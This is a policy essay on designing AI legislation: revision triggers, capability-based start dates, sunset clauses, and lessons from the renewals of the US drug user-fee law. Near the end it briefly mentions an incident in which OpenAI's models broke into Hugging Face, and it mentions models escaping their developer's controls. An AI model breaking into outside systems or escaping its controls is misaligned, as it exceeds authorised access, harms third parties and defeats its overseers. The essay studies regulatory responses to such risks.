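Thibault Schrepel proposes that a revision of the law itself should start once either reported incidents or compliance costs for small companies pass a set threshold. In his essay for The Regulatory Review, he proposes collecting the data partly through machine-readable reports. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, he adds that basic principles should stay stable in the main legislation, while technical thresholds change through secondary rules.

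The two triggers would usually call for opposite changes, since a rise in incidents suggests that the rules are too weak and a rise in costs suggests that they are too burdensome. If both figures passed their thresholds in the same year, legislators would have to reconsider the Act, but they could not tell from the triggers what to change. The triggers would still be useful because the Commission would no longer control when a revision begins.

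Each measure also depends on people with an interest in the result. Companies would supply most of the cost figures, and those that wanted lighter rules could inflate them by counting ordinary engineering work as compliance. Companies also have a reason not to look for or report their failures, because a higher incident count makes tighter rules more likely. Independent audits of a sample of reports would help with both problems.

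A trigger for revision also needs a deadline for completing the revision. The US air pollution reviews had a fixed five-year cycle, and the EPA still finished many of them late. Schrepel's thresholds could start a review promptly without requiring anyone to complete it.

### Bringing dates forward when capability jumps

The same formula could bring a duty forward when AI becomes more dangerous. Illinois will require large developers to publish frameworks and undergo outside audits from 1 January 2028. Legislators could have set the framework duty to start on that date or three months after an independent body certified that a model had reached a specified level of hacking ability, whichever came first. If the body certified this on 1 March 2027, developers would have to publish frameworks by 1 June, seven months early.

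Application dates that depend on events would work only for duties that companies can meet at short notice. A large developer can write a safety framework in three months, particularly if California already requires one, but it cannot hire an outside auditor that quickly if there are too few auditors. For duties that take longer, legislators could adopt Austria's idea of starting the requirement early but delaying the fines.

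The governments that rejected the Commission's trigger would probably dislike this one as well, since a company could not know its deadline in advance. Their objection is weaker for frontier developers, who would have some warning because they can see their own models improving, than for a small company that must comply because a rival has made a breakthrough.

Under a capability trigger, companies gain if nobody discovers how capable their models are, just as they gain from late standards under a readiness trigger. The developer usually finds out first, and it could postpone its own duties by testing less or by keeping a strong model for internal use. A capability trigger could therefore work only if legislators required developers to share their test results or let an outside body test unreleased models.

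## Sunset clauses and compulsory renewal

A sunset clause ends a law, or a power under it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters hope that expiry will remove AI rules that no longer fit the technology, because somebody would have to defend each rule again every few years.

A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause because it requires only a report. California's Department of Technology must report every year on SB 53's definitions, but the law stays in force whatever the department recommends. The "sunset date" in REACH starts a restriction rather than ending a rule, since companies may not sell or use a listed substance after that date without authorisation.

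Dickinson and Frazier want AI statutes to contain both sunset and review clauses. They say the statute should specify who will conduct the review, which measures matter and which findings should lead to revision or repeal. Otherwise, they warn, a review can become "mere bureaucratic pageantry". A report a year before the expiry date would at least give legislators some evidence for their vote.

### Who has to win the vote

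*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) points out that permanent and temporary laws formally differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing. Opponents of a permanent American law normally need both chambers of Congress and the president's signature to repeal it. Under a sunset clause, the law's supporters need the same approval to renew it, so either chamber can end the law by not voting on renewal.

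American legislators have used sunset clauses since the 18th century. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that an import tax without an end date would let the president or a single chamber block its repeal. The US Constitution limits funding for the army to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit because Congress would have to regularly debate the need for an army, and the opposition could alert the public.

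Gersen finds this plausible but not certain. A temporary law may be easier to pass, and legislators may examine it less closely at renewal. The US Congress let a ban on certain assault weapons expire after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. But in March 2006, after a fierce debate and a three-month extension, it renewed most of the temporary provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, the anti-terrorism law it had passed after the September 2001 attacks.

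Gersen also questions the assumption that temporary laws take more political effort overall. Supporters have to pass the law again, but the first vote is probably easier, and opponents have little reason to seek repeal of a law that will soon expire.

### What expiry does to lobbying and investment

A sunset clause changes what a law is worth to a company that benefits from it. Suppose the law brings the company a benefit v every year, and the company values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's. By Gersen's reasoning, a permanent law is worth v/(1 − δ), and a law that ends for good after n years is worth v(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the permanent law is worth 10v and a five-year law about 4.1v, so the company should be willing to spend less than half as much on lobbying for the five-year law.

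But the company will have to lobby again at each renewal, and legislators may gain more from several short deals than from one long one. If the company also expects a 90% chance of renewal every five years, the temporary law is worth about 8.7v, nearly as much as a permanent one, so an expiry date has little effect when companies expect the law to be renewed.

Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, similarly find from data on American states that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and legislators renew by active choice rather than habit. The gains varied considerably between states. Many states adopted regular sunset reviews of their agencies in the late 1970s. Gersen reports that these soon fell out of favour because they took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little.

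An expiry date can also discourage investment in compliance. An audit firm would hesitate to train specialists for Illinois's yearly AI audits if the requirement might disappear within a few years, and developers might choose a cheap temporary system over a better permanent one. However, some effects of a law can outlast it. *After the sunset*, an article on temporary legislation, argues that such laws also influence compliance that does not depend on enforcement. For example, a developer that built a monitoring system to meet a reporting duty might keep it because its engineers find it useful.

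### Temporary rules for uncertain risks

Gersen thinks temporary laws have the clearest advantage when governments face a newly recognised risk and their first judgement is likely to be wrong. Ranchordás (2015) makes a similar case for temporary rules on innovative products. When regulators cannot make informed predictions, she suggests they either test temporary rules or use a "sunrise clause", which delays when a rule takes effect. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, she argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to give people enough certainty in the long run, because a law that never changes stops matching the society it governs.

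Under experimental legislation, a government applies a rule for a limited time, often to only some of the people or places it could cover, and then evaluates the results. This could work for AI hiring tools, since thousands of employers could take part and researchers could compare those under the rule with the rest. Legislators would learn much less from testing rules for frontier models this way, because only a few companies train them.

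The main objection to sunset clauses is that legislators may not use them as an opportunity to learn. In *Lasting legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. Whether this holds for AI would depend partly on who collects the evidence before the renewal vote, since legislators need incident reports, audits or studies to make a good decision.

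### Thirty-four years of drug user fees

American drug regulation has a long record of compulsory renewal. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the FDA charge drug companies fees to fund reviews of their products. This authority expires after five years unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done six times.

For over 20 years, FDA had wanted to charge drug companies fees, but the companies feared that the government would use the money to reduce its debt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, the median approval took 29 months in the late 1980s. The industry dropped its opposition once FDA agreed to targets for review times and Congress promised that fees would add to public funding instead of replacing it.

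The table combines the Congressional Research Service's history with FDA's own summary of each version.

| Date of law | Fiscal years | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 1992 | 1993–1997 | Fees for reviewing applications; first review targets |
| 21 November 1997 | 1998–2002 | Fees also pay for advice during drug development; some targets tightened |
| 12 June 2002 | 2003–2007 | Fees also pay for safety monitoring, for up to three years after approval |
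| 27 September 2007 | 2008–2012 | Three-year limit removed; more money for drug safety |
| 9 July 2012 | 2013–2017 | New review programme for novel drugs; more electronic applications |
| 18 August 2017 | 2018–2022 | Simpler fees; pilot schemes for computer modelling and new trial designs |
| 30 September 2022 | 2023–2027 | More support for cell and gene therapies and digital health |

Renewal helped Congress keep the programme current. In 2002 it let FDA spend fees on monitoring new drugs for three years after approval. In 2007 it removed the limit, so fees could support safety work for as long as a drug was on sale. Congress might have made the same changes under a permanent law, but it would have had less reason to consider them on a regular schedule.

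A useful programme can also come close to lapsing. President Bush signed the 2007 renewal three days before the federal fiscal year ended on 30 September, and President Biden signed the 2022 renewal on the last day. The 1997 renewal came more than seven weeks after the first term had ended.

### Faster reviews and later safety problems

Reviews became much faster under the fee programme. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) examined 1,355 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022. The median review took 26.6 months before the 1992 law and 9.9 months after the 2012 renewal.

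The sunset clause explains only part of the faster approvals, if any. Fees paid for more reviewers, and a permanent law could have raised the same money. Congress also created new routes to faster approval. The share of new drugs that received at least one special designation or used an expedited route rose from 49% before the 1992 law to 74% after the 2012 renewal.

The review targets may have had a drawback. The FDA aims to decide on most standard applications within ten months and on priority applications within six. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved shortly before these deadlines with drugs approved at other times. They checked whether each drug was later withdrawn or given a "black box" warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label.

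The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. He admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of results.

| Version | Safety problems, approved near the deadline | Safety problems, other drugs |
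|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs. With so few cases, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 18 percentage points. A few classification errors could therefore change the result considerably.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a later study, covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. It found that FDA's decisions piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The paper's explanation is that everyone notices a missed deadline at once, while a poor decision may take years to come to light. Data from FDA's advisory committees suggested that rushed reviewers had less time for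 the last stages of the work, such as deciding how to warn doctors and patients about risks. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines could do more good than harm, because patients get useful drugs sooner.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this study also contained data errors and ignored other factors that could explain the link. For instance, a drug with an uncertain balance of benefits and risks might take reviewers until the deadline to assess and also cause more problems later, even if the deadline did no harm. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had criticised the 2008 study, so neither side was neutral. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody could assign drugs to deadlines at random.

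These deadlines applied to individual drugs, not to the fee law, but FDA and the companies negotiate the review targets at each renewal of the law. A regulator whose budget depends on renewal has a strong reason to meet any target that legislators can easily check. If an AI law set a similar target for testing new models, officials might finish on time by leaving out the tests that take longest.

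Under the draft terms for 2028 to 2032, if an inspection finds problems at a factory, FDA could extend the deadline once, by three months, while the company responds, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). But RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals program enhancements in commitment letter* reports that the targets for reviewing new drugs would stay the same.

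### Who negotiates the renewal

FDA and the drug industry negotiate each renewal in private and send Congress a letter listing what FDA promises to do in return for the fees. Since the 2000s FDA has had to hold parallel meetings with patients, consumers and other members of the public.

Those meetings are less independent of the industry than they sound. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026) studied the minutes of 22 of them in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*. In the most recent round studied, 45 of 54 attendees had ties to drug companies. Such ties can be as slight as a joint project, and a patient group that takes a company's money may still disagree with it. Even so, the companies had private talks with FDA as well as many connections to the people in the public meetings.

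Industry fees provided over 70% of the FDA's budget for human drugs in 2025. Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach, in *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, warn that this dependence may help the industry win favourable policies. The agency cannot easily walk away from talks that decide most of its budget. An AI regulator that relied on developers' fees could face the same problem.

Hardly anyone wants the fees to stop, so renewal is also a convenient way to pass other measures, including the priorities of the government of the day. The current draft comes with proposals to halve the application fee for companies that include data from an early clinical trial in the United States, and to limit a small-business waiver to American firms. In 2017 Congress passed the renewal in a law with eight other titles, on subjects such as medical devices and generic drugs.

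### Expiry dates in AI law

Utah included a sunset clause in its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which requires some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. The act took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. In 2025 legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty. The early expiry date probably encouraged them to review the law while it was still new, although New York rewrote its RAISE Act almost as quickly without an approaching expiry date.

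The EU's AI Act puts a time limit on the Commission's power to update it through delegated acts. The version adopted in 2024 set a five-year term from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the term ends. The power then continues automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end of the term.

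The Commission's delegated power to update the compute threshold and the high-risk list renews unless legislators act to stop it, which is the opposite of an ordinary sunset clause. That default makes sense here because a stricter sunset could make the Act go out of date faster. If the delegation ended in 2029, the threshold and the list would stay in force, but the Commission could no longer update them.

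The 2026 amendment's stopgap for testing bodies also ends, in January 2028. The high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products start to apply about six months later, so the stopgap will mainly help manufacturers that seek certification early. Parliament and the Council may have to extend it if too few bodies have qualified under the new rules by then.

American federal politicians have also proposed temporary deregulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision in July. AI changes so much in ten years that the expiry date would have done little for people who needed protection in the meantime.

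### How long an AI law should last

A five-year AI law passed in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, would first come up for renewal in December 2026. Even at the slower, long-run rate that METR measured, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow about 600-fold in five years. A projection that far ahead is unreliable, but five years is still too long a term for a threshold or a test method.

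Shorter terms, however, can leave too little time for renewal. Preparations for the next drug user-fee law began with a public meeting in July 2025, according to FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. FDA published the draft terms in August 2026, and Congress has to pass the law before 30 September 2027, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. The process will take about 26 months if Congress uses all of that time. If a law with a two-year sunset took that long to renew, negotiators would have to start on the next renewal before they had finished the current one.

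Legislators could set different durations for different parts of an AI law. A compute threshold might expire after two years, while a general duty to report serious incidents might last ten years or have no end date. Gersen's reasoning supports this split, since temporary rules work best where the first judgement is likely to be wrong. A compute threshold depends much more on predictions about technology than a reporting duty does.

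### When a rule lapses

The drug user-fee law survives because its expiry would hurt everyone who negotiates it. FDA would lose most of its money for reviewing drugs, and companies would face slower reviews. Safety duties on AI developers lack this protection. If California's reporting duty expired, developers would save money, and the public might not notice until an incident went unreported. A sunset clause would therefore give companies that oppose the rule an easier way to end it than repeal.

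Many AI companies would prefer a single federal law to separate state laws. If Congress overrode state laws for five years and set the override to expire on the same day as the federal safety duties, developers would have a reason to support renewing both. They would also gain bargaining power over the terms of renewal, as drug companies have.

A law can lapse even when most legislators support it. In 2015 Congress passed a ten-year law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. Both parties largely supported renewing it, but it expired on 30 September 2025, as a spending dispute shut down the federal government. Congress didn't restore it until mid-November. An AI law could expire in similar circumstances, perhaps a few weeks before developers release their most dangerous models yet.

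Expiry also does not produce a better rule. Suppose SB 53 had been due to expire at the end of 2026. Legislators would have had a good reason to widen its definition of a critical safety incident after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But if they had failed to agree, California would have lost the whole law, including the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, which did cover models that escape their developer's controls.

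Legislators can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what replaces an expired provision. They could, for example, have the 10²⁶ compute threshold expire every two years and fall to 10²⁵ unless they vote for another number. Companies that wanted a higher threshold would have to argue for it, which would give them a reason to disclose how much compute their models use. The automatic change could still be wrong, because a lower threshold would cover additional harmless models as well as additional dangerous ones. But if the legislature deadlocked, developers would face a stricter rule instead of no rule.
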